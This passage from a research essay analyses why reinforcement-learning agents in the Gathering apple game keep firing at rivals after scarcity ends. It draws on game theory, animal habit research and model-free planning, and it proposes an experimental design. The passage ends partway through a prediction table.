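Shooting must also work better than the alternatives. An agent would have no reason to fire if it could dodge a hostile rival just as reliably while giving up fewer than 2.5 apples.

### From Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt

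A simple model shows how the payoffs change with supply. A peaceful agent collects apples and ignores its rival. A hostile agent spends five steps aiming, removes its rival for 25 steps, collects apples alone, and attacks again when the rival returns. If both are hostile, neither collects anything while aiming, and each wins half the duels. The table shows the apples one agent collects per 1,000 steps at the three invented supply levels used earlier.

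| Supply | Both peaceful (R) | Hostile against peaceful (T) | Both hostile (P) | Peaceful against hostile (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 100 | 167 | 83 | 17 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Middling | 250 | 275 | 138 | 42 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Plentiful | 500 | 417 | 208 | 83 | Stag Hunt |

At the scarce and middle levels, an agent collects more apples by attacking, whatever its rival does. At the plentiful level, it does best by matching its rival. If the rival is peaceful, the agent collects 500 apples by staying peaceful and 417 by attacking. If the rival is hostile, the agent collects 83 by staying peaceful and 208 by fighting back.

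The plentiful game therefore has two equilibria, situations where neither agent can gain by changing only its own behavior. Both agents are peaceful in one, and both fight in the other. Each agent collects less than half as many apples when both fight as when both are peaceful, but an agent that stopped fighting on its own would collect even fewer.

How peaceful a rival has to be is easiest to work out with the standard Stag Hunt payoffs, where R is 4, T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If the rival is peaceful with probability p, an agent can expect

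- 4p from peace
- 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from attacking.

Peace is better only if 4p is greater than 2p + 1, so the rival must be peaceful more than half the time. For other payoffs the threshold is

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

The model's threshold simplifies to 1 − 2m/N, where m is the number of steps spent aiming and N is the removal time. In the plentiful game above, the threshold is 0.6, but it rises to 0.84 if the agents need only two steps to aim. Agents trained under scarcity have practised aiming a lot, so peace may be harder to restore between them than between two beginners, even if they judge every payoff correctly. If aiming takes five steps and removals last ten steps or less, the threshold is at most zero and the hostile equilibrium disappears.

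Past scarcity can therefore affect behavior in abundance even if the agents have learned correctly. A pair trained under scarcity starts out fighting, while a pair trained in abundance starts out peaceful. Neither pair has a reason to change, even when the apples, rules and learning algorithm are the same for both.

Gathering may become a Stag Hunt when apples are plentiful, but this is only a hypothesis. The dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues measured in Gathering were mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas, whereas their hunting game, Wolfpack, produced all three standard types. They do not state how many versions of Gathering, if any, were Stag Hunts, or how plentiful apples were in them. Their finding that agents do not learn to attack when apples are very plentiful doesn't show that the game is then a Stag Hunt. Two beginners with poor aim would probably learn not to attack in a Stag Hunt, but they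 would also do so in a game with neither greed nor fear.

### Whether learning restores peace

If both agents keep learning, they might move from the hostile equilibrium to the peaceful one. Researchers have studied this in games where each player chooses directly between cooperating and defecting, which are much simpler than Gathering. Their results differ, largely because they used different models.

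The most pessimistic claim comes from Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*. In their Stag Hunt, a player that hunts stag earns r_c if its partner does the same and r_s if not, while a player that hunts hare earns r_h either way. Hunting stag pays only if the partner does so with a probability above

p* = (r_h − r_s) / (r_c − r_s)

The threshold is 0.70 for payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, and 0.33 for payoffs of 3, 1 and 0. Below the threshold, each update on average makes the player less likely to hunt stag, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the collapse is irreversible.

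That conclusion holds only if the partner also stays below the threshold. If something else made the partner cooperative, the same learning rule would raise the player's cooperation again. Two hostile agents might therefore keep each other hostile, although either could become cooperative again with a peaceful partner.

The paper's experiments also give the claim little support. In one, a player using the learning algorithm PPO faced an opponent that did not learn and drew a new random strategy at every step. Such an opponent hunts stag about half the time, so with a threshold of 0.70 the player should have settled on hare. Instead, it hunted stag about 63 per cent of the time. In another experiment, ordinary learners stayed above 90 per cent cooperation even with 40 per cent noise in the partner's behavior.

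In their study of exploration, Geng and colleagues also find that learners can get stuck in defection, but they identify a way for them to escape. Their two players start in a prosperous state, where each earns 4 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, they earn nothing. Any defection moves the game into a degraded state, where the players earn nothing and which has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step.

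When players value future reward, a Prisoner's Dilemma can become something like a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player that defects against a reliable cooperator gains 1 immediately but loses about 25 in discounted future reward. A player that cooperates with a defector loses 1 and protects no future reward, because the defector ruins the environment anyway.

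Without exploration, defection can remain an attractor, a state that learning returns to after small disturbances. Cooperation can then last once established but may not recover after a collapse. At a weak exploration strength of 0.5, the players reach cooperation from only about half of the starting policies. At 1.5, they reach it from every starting policy that gives both actions some chance. Even stronger exploration can undermine cooperation because it weakens every preference, including the one for cooperating.

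Solving the model for two identical players shows why moderate exploration gets them out of defection. Cooperation becomes the better choice once both players cooperate about 48 per cent of the time in the prosperous state. At an exploration strength of 0.5, players stuck in defection cooperate only about 13 per cent of the time, well below that threshold. At 1.5, exploration pushes them closer to an even split between cooperating and defecting. Each increase in cooperation then makes the prosperous state last longer and raises the value of cooperating further, until they pass the threshold. At 5.5, they explore so much that they choose almost at random.

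*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another study led by the same researcher, shows that chance can also help learners stop defecting. Its Q-learning players start with action values that favour defection and play a Stag Hunt with payoffs R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. They moved to cooperation faster when each update averaged over a smaller batch of experience, which makes updates noisier. With large batches, they kept defecting.

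Luck can make a player that prefers defection switch to cooperation. The players in this experiment choose at random on 10 per cent of steps, so a player that prefers defection still cooperates on 5 per cent. Against such a partner, the average immediate payoff is 0.2 for cooperating and 1.05 for defecting. Suppose the player updates after every experience with a learning rate of 0.1. If its partner cooperates on three of the player's cooperative tries in a row, the player's estimate for cooperating rises from 0.2 to 1.23, which exceeds the 1.05 for defecting, and it switches. The chance of this in any given run of three tries is 1 in 8,000. Updating on a large batch averages out such luck.

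Players can also move from mutual non-cooperation to cooperation more easily in this Stag Hunt than in the plentiful game in the table. Its threshold is one third instead of 0.6, so cooperating is worthwhile even with a less cooperative partner. The players also learn by self-play, where one set of action values controls both sides, so both switch to cooperation together. Two separate agents in Gathering would each have to stop fighting while the other might still be shooting.

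Recovery in the study's game with a changing environment depends on two other favourable conditions. First, mutual cooperation restores the productive state on the next step, whereas players in the exploration model can only wait for it to recover. Second, exploration starts at 100 per cent and then declines. The players' values favour defection at first, but they act at random, so each initially meets a partner that cooperates half the time. Agents coming out of a scarce game of Gathering with exploration already down to 10 per cent would not start with this random play.

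More exploration has the opposite effect in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026). In that study, 900 agents on a grid each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours, and one deep Q-network chose every agent's actions. The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards. Weng and Lee measured cooperation with learning switched off and the same low level of randomness in every test, so the decline reflects what the network had learned.

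According to the paper, cooperation is sensitive to exploration because 900 agents in different situations share one network, which receives only each agent's last action and those of its neighbours. The same five actions can reflect stable cooperation at one stage of training and a random lapse at another. Cooperation became much less sensitive to exploration when the network's input also included how much the agents were exploring and how far training had progressed. Dividing the agents into ten groups with separate networks also reduced the sensitivity, but these agents cooperated much less to begin with.

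The game also matters. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns more in each round whatever the neighbours do, so exploration cannot simply move the agents to a peaceful equilibrium, as it can in a Stag Hunt. Weng and Lee also found that the learned values of cooperating and defecting became almost equal as exploration increased, so the agents may have lost any clear preference rather than learned to strongly prefer defection. In Gathering, each agent has its own network, which avoids the problem of a shared one.

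Conflict can also last because it keeps resources scarce. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) models a population in which cooperation builds up a shared resource and defection depletes it. In one version, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the resource is empty, but cooperation is always the better choice when the resource is full. Populations that start with little cooperation and few resources end in lasting depletion, while those with a better start reach high cooperation and a full resource.

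An experimenter who kept that resource full would end the conflict, because cooperation would then have the higher payoff, even against defectors. The payoffs change with the resource so that greed and fear both disappear when it is half full. The model therefore never produces fear without greed, the combination that could sustain fighting in Gathering. It better describes the commons game, where the agents cause the scarcity themselves.

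In all of these models, peace takes a single choice, so an agent can easily try it by accident. In Gathering, an agent that prefers to fire at every step, and explores on 10 per cent of steps, does something else on only 8.75 per cent of steps. The chance that it holds its fire for five steps in a row is about five in a million. Geng and colleagues note more generally that random individual actions may not produce new patterns of behavior when cooperation takes a coordinated series of actions. Exploration might therefore do less to restore peace in Gathering than their model suggests.

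Random actions are also less threatening in Gathering, because a peaceful agent's dozen or so random shots per episode are mostly unaimed. Peace between two agents should therefore survive ordinary exploration more easily than in a game where every random defection does harm.

### What a peaceful rival would reveal

Self-sustaining conflict depends on the rival, so it should end if the rival becomes reliably peaceful and the agent can respond to the change. Carry-over should continue even then, because the fixed policy does not depend on whether the rival is a threat. An experimenter could test this by replacing the rival with an agent that never fires.

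The result would be misleading if the experimenter also fixed the agent's weights. An agent without memory can't tell a peaceful rival from a hostile one that hasn't fired yet, so it would probably keep shooting even if it had learned to shoot in self-defence. For conflict to end, the agent must either keep learning or have both a memory and experience with both kinds of rival, which would let it recognize a peaceful one and hold its fire.

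To test whether rivals keep each other aggressive, one scarcity-trained agent could keep learning beside a peaceful rival while two others keep learning together. Attacks caused by slow unlearning should fade in both cases. If the two scarcity-trained agents are still fighting long after the first has stopped attacking its peaceful rival, the fighting itself is probably keeping them hostile. This test would work less well in the commons game, where the only agent with a beam learned to tag rivals that could not tag it back.

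## Tests that separate stored value from current calculation

Testing an agent against a peaceful rival can show whether its attacks depend on the rival, but not how it chooses them. The agent may fire because earlier rewards gave firing a high stored value, or because it calculates from current information that firing will bring more apples. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats that press levers for food. After training, they changed the consequences of pressing and observed whether the rats adjusted their behavior.

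### Making the food worthless

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet and gave them another type for free. They then gave each rat an aversion to one food by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they returned the rats to the lever, which no longer produced food, rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food.

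Both groups had fallen ill after eating, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because pressing produced nothing. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced a certain food, and that this food made them sick.

In outcome devaluation tests, psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines after its outcome loses value, and habitual if it continues. The result often depends on the amount of training. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reports that animals with extensive training often keep performing the action that used to bring food. Disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps actions sensitive to devaluation. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov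 and colleagues, 2024) reports that disrupting the prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect. These opposite effects suggest that the brain has at least two ways of choosing an action.

### Breaking the link between action and reward

Another test, contingency degradation, leaves the food attractive but makes the action pointless. The experimenter delivers food at the same rate whether or not the rat presses the lever. The effect of pressing is the difference

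P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose pressing a lever raises a rat's chance of getting a pellet within the next second from zero to 0.1. If pellets then start arriving with probability 0.1 whether or not the rat presses, pressing no longer makes a difference, although a rat that keeps pressing gets as much food as before. A goal-directed rat should press less, while a habitual one should continue.

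The end of scarcity in Gathering is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation. Each apple still earns a reward of 1, but removing the rival no longer gets the agent more apples. In the earlier examples, it adds 0.1 apples per step under scarcity and none in abundance. However, the agent's total reward also rises several times over when scarcity ends, which a well-designed contingency test would avoid.

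Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, describe an experiment by Schulz on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment shows how to change the link between action and reward without changing the total reward. It does not show whether an old action persists, because it measured only the ability to learn something new.

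Rats can detect a changed link without any signal. In a maze task that Mugan and colleagues describe, food lies to the left, to the right or on alternating sides, and the experimenters switch the rule without warning. After long practice with one rule, a rat runs nearly the same path every time. When the rule switches, its path varies more, and it often pauses at the decision point to look one way and then the other. Once it has learned the new rule, it settles into a new fixed path. Mugan and colleagues interpret the pauses as a return to planning.

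A Gathering agent has no equivalent of this return. Its rate of random exploration depends on how long it has trained, and an unexpected run of rewards does not raise that rate.

### Habits as stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that goal-directed actions come from model-based learning and habits from model-free learning. In the lever experiment, suppose that eating the pellet is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so pressing the lever is worth 0.9. The rat then learns, away from the lever, that eating the pellet is worth 0. A model-based learner predicts that pressing produces a pellet and uses the pellet's new value to calculate that pressing is now worth 0. A model-free learner still has a stored value of 0.9 for pressing, because it has not pressed the lever since the food lost its value.

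The proposal also explains the effect of long training. As Carvalho and colleagues summarize it, the brain has both kinds of controller and relies on whichever has the more certain estimate. Stored values are unreliable at first, because information about a reward takes many repetitions to reach the actions that led to it. After extensive training, they become more reliable than a noisy simulation of the future, so the brain relies on habit.

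The agents in Gathering have no planning system, so more training cannot turn a planned attack into a habitual one. It can still improve their aim or strengthen their preference for firing.

### Stored predictions instead of stored values

An animal can pass a devaluation test without planning. Between stored values and a full model of the world lies the successor representation, which stores how often each later situation tends to follow from the present one, with distant visits counting for less. The value of an action is then

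Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, a, s′) is the discounted number of future visits to situation s′ after action a, and R(s′) is the reward there. If a food loses its value, only R changes. The agent multiplies its old predictions by the new rewards, and its choice changes at once.

The successor representation is as easy to learn as a stored value. *Predictive representations* gives an update rule almost the same as Q-learning's, except that it corrects errors in predicted visits rather than in predicted reward. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes the general point that the kind of learning that produces stored values can also produce choices that look model-based, if the learner uses the successor representation.

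*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people learn like this. Participants first learned two sequences of situations. One went from 1 to 3 to 5 and ended with $10, and the other went from 2 to 4 to 6 and ended with $1. They then started from situations 3 and 4, so they never saw 1 or 2. Sometimes the rewards had been swapped, with $1 now at 5 and $10 at 6. Other times the paths had been swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Finally, participants chose whether to start at 1 or 2. After either change, 2 was the better choice.

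| Type of learner | Choice after rewards swap | Choice after paths swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | 1 (worse) | 1 (worse) |
| Successor representation | 2 (better) | 1 (worse) |
| Model-based | 2 (better) | 2 (better) |

The learner with a successor representation fails when the paths swap because it still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5. It has not visited state 1 since the change, so it could not correct the prediction.

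Participants adapted to both changes, but did significantly better when the rewards had swapped. A mixture of stored action values and model-based planning would not produce this difference, because neither handles one change better than the other. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine model-based planning with a successor representation.

A purely model-based learner could produce the same pattern if it updated its knowledge of rewards faster than its knowledge of paths. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study with a similar task, simulates a learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths. In the example above, this learner would change its estimates from $10 and $1 to $1.90 and $9.10 after seeing the swapped rewards once, and would switch to 2. After seeing the swapped paths once, it would change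 them only to $7.30 and $3.70, and would still choose 1.

Momennejad and colleagues therefore added a condition in which participants' choices determined what they experienced, and a situation they had learned to avoid became rewarding. Only the rewards changed, so a learner that quickly updates its reward estimates should do well. A learner using a successor representation does badly, because the representation still predicts few visits to the situation it used to avoid. Participants did about as badly as when the paths had changed, and significantly worse than after the ordinary change in rewards. This favours the successor representation. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues' description of such inflexibility as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

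The distinction matters for Gathering because making apples plentiful changes the outcomes of actions but not the reward for each apple. For example, an agent might store the discounted number of apples it expects after each action, instead of action values, with 12 for firing and 10 for gathering. If apples became worthless, the value of both actions would drop to zero and the agent would no longer prefer firing. If apples became plentiful, the correct numbers would be 49.5 for firing and 50 for gathering, but the agent would still have 12 and 10 stored and would still fire. It would therefore pass a devaluation test but remain aggressive when apples are plentiful.

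### Habits without stored values

*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) questions whether habits depend on stored values at all. In its model, each time an animal performs an action in a situation, it becomes more likely to repeat that action there, whatever the result. A rat keeps pressing a lever because it has already pressed it hundreds of times, and the food matters only because it made the rat press in the first place. The model also predicts insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation.

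These two ideas of habit make different predictions if learning continues after an action stops producing rewards. Each further try lowers the action's stored value but, in the model by Miller and colleagues, strengthens the habit. If every repetition closed a tenth of the gap between the habit's current strength and a maximum of 1, a habit starting at 0 would reach 0.88 after twenty repetitions, even if none were rewarded. Another controller would have to stop the action before the habit could weaken.

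Q-learning does not strengthen an action merely because the agent has repeated it. A Gathering agent could fire millions of times and still stop once its value for firing fell below its value for another action.

Programmers can add a habit of this kind. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built characters for three-dimensional scenes, controlled by a language model. Each possible action has an estimated value Q, based on its predicted consequences, and a separate habit strength H. Both range from 0 to 1, and the character chooses the action with the largest

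U = wQ + (1 − w)H

where w is the weight on goal-directed control. Take a habitual action with a value of 0.2 and a strength of 0.9, and a planned action with a value of 0.7 and no habit strength. If w is 0.8, the scores are 0.34 and 0.56, and the character follows its plan. Stress lowers w. At 0.4 the scores are 0.62 and 0.28, and the character follows its habit.

Bao and colleagues compiled 571 everyday habits from published research and had a language model assign some of them, with different strengths, to each character. Because the characters do not acquire these habits by repetition, the system shows how a habit can override a higher value, but not how training would produce such a habit.

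Research on people has also weakened the idea that long training reliably creates habits. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) note in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that many studies have induced habits in healthy rats simply by overtraining them. In five experiments, the researchers failed to do the same in people.

More recent studies have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on a mobile app and found that participants with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation. But participants who engaged more with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more training and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, participants who relied more on model-free learning were also more goal-directed, which is the opposite of what the standard mapping of model-free learning to habit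 predicts. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour. However, it excluded about half of the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another, and it did not compare its measure with other tests of habit.

### What a devaluation test could show in a game agent

Leibo and colleagues limit their model to cooperation that arises "by habit" because deep Q-networks belong to a class of algorithms generally considered the leading theory of habit learning in animals. The objections from Miller and colleagues and the human experiments make this comparison with animals less secure than it seemed in 2017. Whether or not the comparison holds, the agents choose by stored values, because Leibo and colleagues built them that way.

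A hidden devaluation test on a fixed Q-network would reveal nothing new. If an experimenter made apples worthless without changing how they look, the network would choose the same action, because its input and weights would be the same. Reward affects the network only during training. A hidden change in respawn time poses the same problem. Even a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit has had a chance to learn that the food makes it sick, but a fixed network has had no comparable experience.

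A fairer test would first let the agent learn that the reward is now worthless, separately from the action that used to produce it. The result would then depend on whether the agent also learns from stored past steps. In the lever example, a Q-learner that learned only from its latest step would still value pressing at 0.9. A deep Q-network also learns from past steps, including those where pressing produced a pellet. Whenever it samples one of these, it moves the value of pressing towards 0.9 times the current value of eating. As the value of eating falls to zero, so does the value of pressing, even if the agent never touches the lever again.

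A deep Q-network could thus pass a devaluation test that a simpler Q-learner would fail, although neither has a model. The network's store of past steps is a crude record of which outcomes follow which actions. The effect would be gradual, because the store also contains old steps in which eating earned a reward. If these made up half of the samples, eating would be worth about 0.5 and pressing about 0.45. This is a deduction from the update rule, and no experiment seems to have tested it in Gathering.

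The question is more open for agents with a model of the world. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) designed an agent that controls a simulated robot by habit or by planning. The agent learns rewarded actions through ordinary reinforcement learning and also learns to predict what it will see next. A small internal variable, called "intention" in the paper, steers its actions. When acting by habit, the agent draws its intention at random from a fixed distribution. To reach a goal, it searches for an intention whose predicted observations match the goal. Its weights stay fixed during the search, so it can pursue a new goal without more training.

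An agent that plans may keep attacking if its model is out of date. If it learned under scarcity, it might still predict that a picked apple will take 40 steps to reappear, and so calculate that removing its rival would increase its reward. Its shots would look the same as those of an agent with a high stored value for firing. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by checking the agent's predictions. If it predicts that apples will reappear quickly and fires anyway, an outdated model does not explain the firing.

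Letting the agents keep learning would also help distinguish planning from stored values. Once a planning agent has learned how quickly apples return, it should stop attacking in every situation where that rate removes the motive. An agent with stored values may stop in some situations and continue in others until it has relearned the value of attacking in each.

### Planning in networks trained without a model

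A model-free training method gives a network no model or planning procedure, but the network may develop something similar if that helps it earn reward. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network with memory to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. It solved levels it had never seen, and solved more of them when it had extra time to compute before its first move. A network that only looked up a stored response to each image would probably not benefit from waiting. But the network could have used the extra time for something other than planning, so the result suggests planning but does not prove it.

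In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the same type of network. They trained simple classifiers that could read from its internal activity, in advance, which squares the player would step onto and where it would push the boxes. Because a network might contain this information without using it, they also altered the activity in levels with a short route and a long one. When they changed it to favour the long route, the player tended to take that route. This is much better evidence than the classifiers' results that the network uses the plan to choose its moves.

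*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), reports that changing a network's internal activity gave similar control over its later moves. In difficult positions, the network also sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a course of action.

A network that plans in this way could still fail a devaluation test. The Sokoban network calculates how to get boxes onto the marked squares, but its preference for that goal comes from earlier rewards. If an experimenter stopped rewarding this and kept the weights fixed, the network would presumably keep planning effective routes to a goal that no longer earned reward. An agent in a resource game might likewise plan how to corner a rival while relying on a stored preference for removing rivals.

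The original Gathering agents are unlikely to plan internally, because their small networks have no memory and compute a response to each image in a single pass. The Sokoban networks, by contrast, carry information from one step to the next and repeat their computation several times per step. Larger agents with memory might also plan in Gathering, and labeling them "model-free" would not rule this out.

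### Why behavior alone is not enough

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents. They would train two identical copies of an agent to give certain responses for reward, one briefly and the other at length. Then they would make one outcome worthless, either by telling both copies that it is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. They have not yet run the experiment.

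An agent might keep responding for a worthless outcome for at least two reasons. It might have an overly strong habit, a direct link from a cue to a response. Or it might know too little about which response earns which outcome to adjust its choice when an outcome loses its value. Schulz and Scheuber take both explanations from research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. In an experiment they describe, patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants but knew less about which outcome each response earned. The patients were also more likely to keep responding after some outcomes had become worthless.

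| Test | Excessive habit | Poor knowledge of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Only long training causes persistence | Persistence is similar after both |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Knowledge is intact | Knowledge is impaired |
| Silence the link from cue to response | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome | The agent continues |

Schulz and Scheuber argue that behavior is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a devaluation task is simple and a system can solve it in many ways. Language models were also trained on text about habits, so an agent might reproduce the expected effect of long training only because that text describes it. Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely mainly on silencing the link inside the network, which changes the mechanism but not the text the agent is given.

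They support the argument with the history of learned helplessness, another case of behavior that outlasts its cause. After dogs and rats receive shocks they can't escape, they fail to escape later shocks even when escape is possible. For decades, the standard explanation was that the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. But passivity could also be the default response to prolonged shock, a response that animals learn to suppress when they have control. Both explanations predicted the same behavior in every shock experiment.

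Researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to stop the shocks, so they had no reason to conclude that their actions made no difference. But in a new task a day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had control over the shocks. This supports the idea that control normally suppresses a passive default, and that the silenced region is necessary for the suppression to last.

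An equivalent intervention on a language model requires separate components for habit and planning. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have these, because the same parts usually contribute to many functions. A game agent built with separate modules for planning and stored values would avoid this difficulty. If it had never trained on text, it also could not have learned its behavior from descriptions of habits.

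## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Gathering is simple enough for one experiment to test all the explanations together. The experimenter can set the respawn time, copy a trained agent exactly, and change a rule of the game without changing what the agent sees. The following design is a new proposal, and its example rates, prices and numbers of runs are invented.

### Training and the switch

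Each pair of agents trains in one of three groups, with a removal time of 25 steps throughout. The scarcity group trains for 40 million steps, as in the original experiments, with apples that return slowly. The abundance group trains for the same number of steps with apples that return quickly. The mixed group alternates between scarce and plentiful episodes for 80 million steps, which gives it as much experience of scarcity as the scarcity group.

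The plentiful game must have enough apples to remove the greed motive, or agents with practised aim might have good reason to keep attacking. To find out how many are enough, the experimenter can run a scripted apple collector alone and then beside a copy of itself, shortening the apples' respawn time until the collector picks as many beside the copy as it does alone.

After training, the experimenter saves every agent and starts each test from an identical copy. Schulz and Scheuber recommend this kind of baseline because any difference between two copies must come from what happened after copying. They add that if the test involves further learning, the copies must also share the stored experience and the training procedure's running statistics. They criticize a study that trapped agents among punishing outcomes and described them as helpless, because it compared them with agents of other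 designs instead of identical agents that had not been trapped.

Copies from the scarcity group then move to the plentiful game for another 40 million steps, while other copies stay in the scarce game. The abundance group also trains for another 40 million steps, so that all agents have trained for the same number of steps at every comparison.

### The persistence score

The main result is the share of the extra firing learned under scarcity that remains after the switch:

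persistence = (rate after the switch − abundance-only rate) / (scarcity rate − abundance-only rate)

Suppose the agents that switched from scarcity to abundance fire 0.20 times per step, the agents that were always in abundance 0.05 times, and the agents that stayed in scarcity 0.30 times. The score is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.6, so 60 per cent of the extra firing remains after the switch. A score of 1 means the switch made no difference to firing, and a score of 0 means the agents that switched fire no more than agents that were never in scarcity.

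The score is unreliable if scarcity barely raised firing. With a scarcity rate of 0.07 and an abundance-only rate of 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the rate after the switch changes the score by 0.5. The experimenter should calculate the score only if the scarcity group clearly fires more than the abundance group before the switch. Similarly, in their tests of adaptation, Wan and colleagues draw no conclusion about an agent that failed to learn the original task well.

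Random shots do not distort the score if all the groups explore equally, because they add the same 0.0125 to each rate and the subtractions remove it.

### Weights, rivals and respawn time

Three manipulations, crossed with one another, give twelve versions of the plentiful game.

- The agent's weights are fixed, or it keeps learning.
- Its rival is its original partner, a peaceful agent, or absent.
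- The image shows the respawn time, or hides it.

The experimenter tests copies with fixed weights to see how the old policy responds to plentiful apples, and copies that keep learning to see whether experience corrects it. For the learning copies, the experimenter can pause learning at intervals and run the current policy for several test episodes, as Wan and colleagues do. When a copy is paired with an original partner, either both agents learn or neither does.

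The best peaceful rival is probably the original partner with its beam blocked, so that it takes its next-best action whenever it would have fired. It would still move much as before. Gallego provides a simpler alternative, a scripted agent that walks to the nearest apple and never fires. Either rival might change the agent's behavior just by being unfamiliar. To control for this, another set of copies of the agent should play against a scarcity-trained agent from a different run.

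The usual beam-use rate divides by the time both agents are in play, so it is undefined when the rival is absent. The experimenter has to count shots per step instead. An agent that fires often with nobody to hit has a general tendency to fire, which is different from aggression towards a rival.

A strip along the edge of the image could show the respawn time, with a brighter strip meaning that apples return faster. The strip must be there from the start of training, so each group needs one set of runs with it and another without. The strip's brightness varies only for the mixed group, so only that group can learn to attack when it is dark and not when it is bright. If mixed agents without the strip attack more in the plentiful game than those with it, some of their attacks happen because they mistake plentiful scenes for scarce ones that look similar.

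### Cutting the links between shots and reward

Shooting a rival increases an agent's reward in three steps. The beam removes the rival, the rival's absence leaves more apples, and the apples earn reward. The experimenter can disable each step, but only in copies of the agent that keep learning, because copies with fixed policies cannot learn about a hidden change.

To break the link between firing the beam and removing a rival, hits have no effect in the game. The rival then stays in view, which gives the agent more chances to shoot. This alone could raise the firing rate for a while.

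The game slows apple regrowth while the rival is out, so that removing it no longer earns an agent extra apples. In the scarce example, an agent picks 0.1 apples per step with the rival present and 0.2 alone, so doubling the respawn time during removals would keep it at 0.1. In the plentiful game, the same rule cancels any extra apples an agent would still gain from a removal.

This break is also useful in the scarce game because it makes attacking pointless, as abundance does, without making apples look plentiful or raising the agent's reward. If agents beside a peaceful rival give up attacking much sooner here than in abundance, then the sudden rise in reward is probably what slows them in abundance, not the lost motive.

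Setting the reward for apples to zero breaks the last link. But an agent then loses no reward by firing, so a small preference for firing might never reverse. A penalty of 0.01 per shot solves this by making firing always worse than not firing.

### A price for each shot

The experimenter can use a larger penalty for firing to measure how much reward an agent will give up to attack. The experimenter assigns different penalties to different copies of the agent, lets them learn, and finds the penalty at which they fire half as often as they do with no penalty.

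The earlier examples give a standard for comparison. Under scarcity, an attack gains about 1.6 apples and requires at least two hits, so an agent that never misses should accept a deduction of up to about 0.8 apples per shot. In the plentiful game beside a peaceful rival, an attack loses 2.5 apples even without a deduction, so the agent should not attack. Beside a hostile rival, attacking may protect the agent. If an attack lowers its chance of being tagged from certainty to one half, it saves 6.25 apples on average and loses 2.5. The net gain of 3.75 apples would justify a deduction of almost 1.9 per shot.

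An agent that is slow to unlearn may also give up reward to fire for a while, but it learns from the penalty to stop. In the earlier example, gathering overtook firing on the sixteenth try. With a penalty of 2, this would happen on about the sixth. The experimenter should therefore measure how much reward agents give up to fire at the end of training, not just after the penalty is introduced.

Fixed copies of the agents no longer learn, so they cannot respond to a penalty for shooting. The experimenter can instead compare how many apples they collect with the beam working and with it blocked. If an agent collects 450 apples per episode with the beam working and 480 with it blocked, shooting reduces its harvest by 30 apples per episode.

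### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation's prediction for a memoryless Q-network in the plentiful game, assuming no other explanation applies. "Stop soon" means within 100 episodes, by which time no steps from the scarce game remain in the agent's store. The agents come from the scarcity group unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Attacking still pays | Carry-over | Slow unlearning | Self-sustaining conflict |
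|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, original partner | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks continue |
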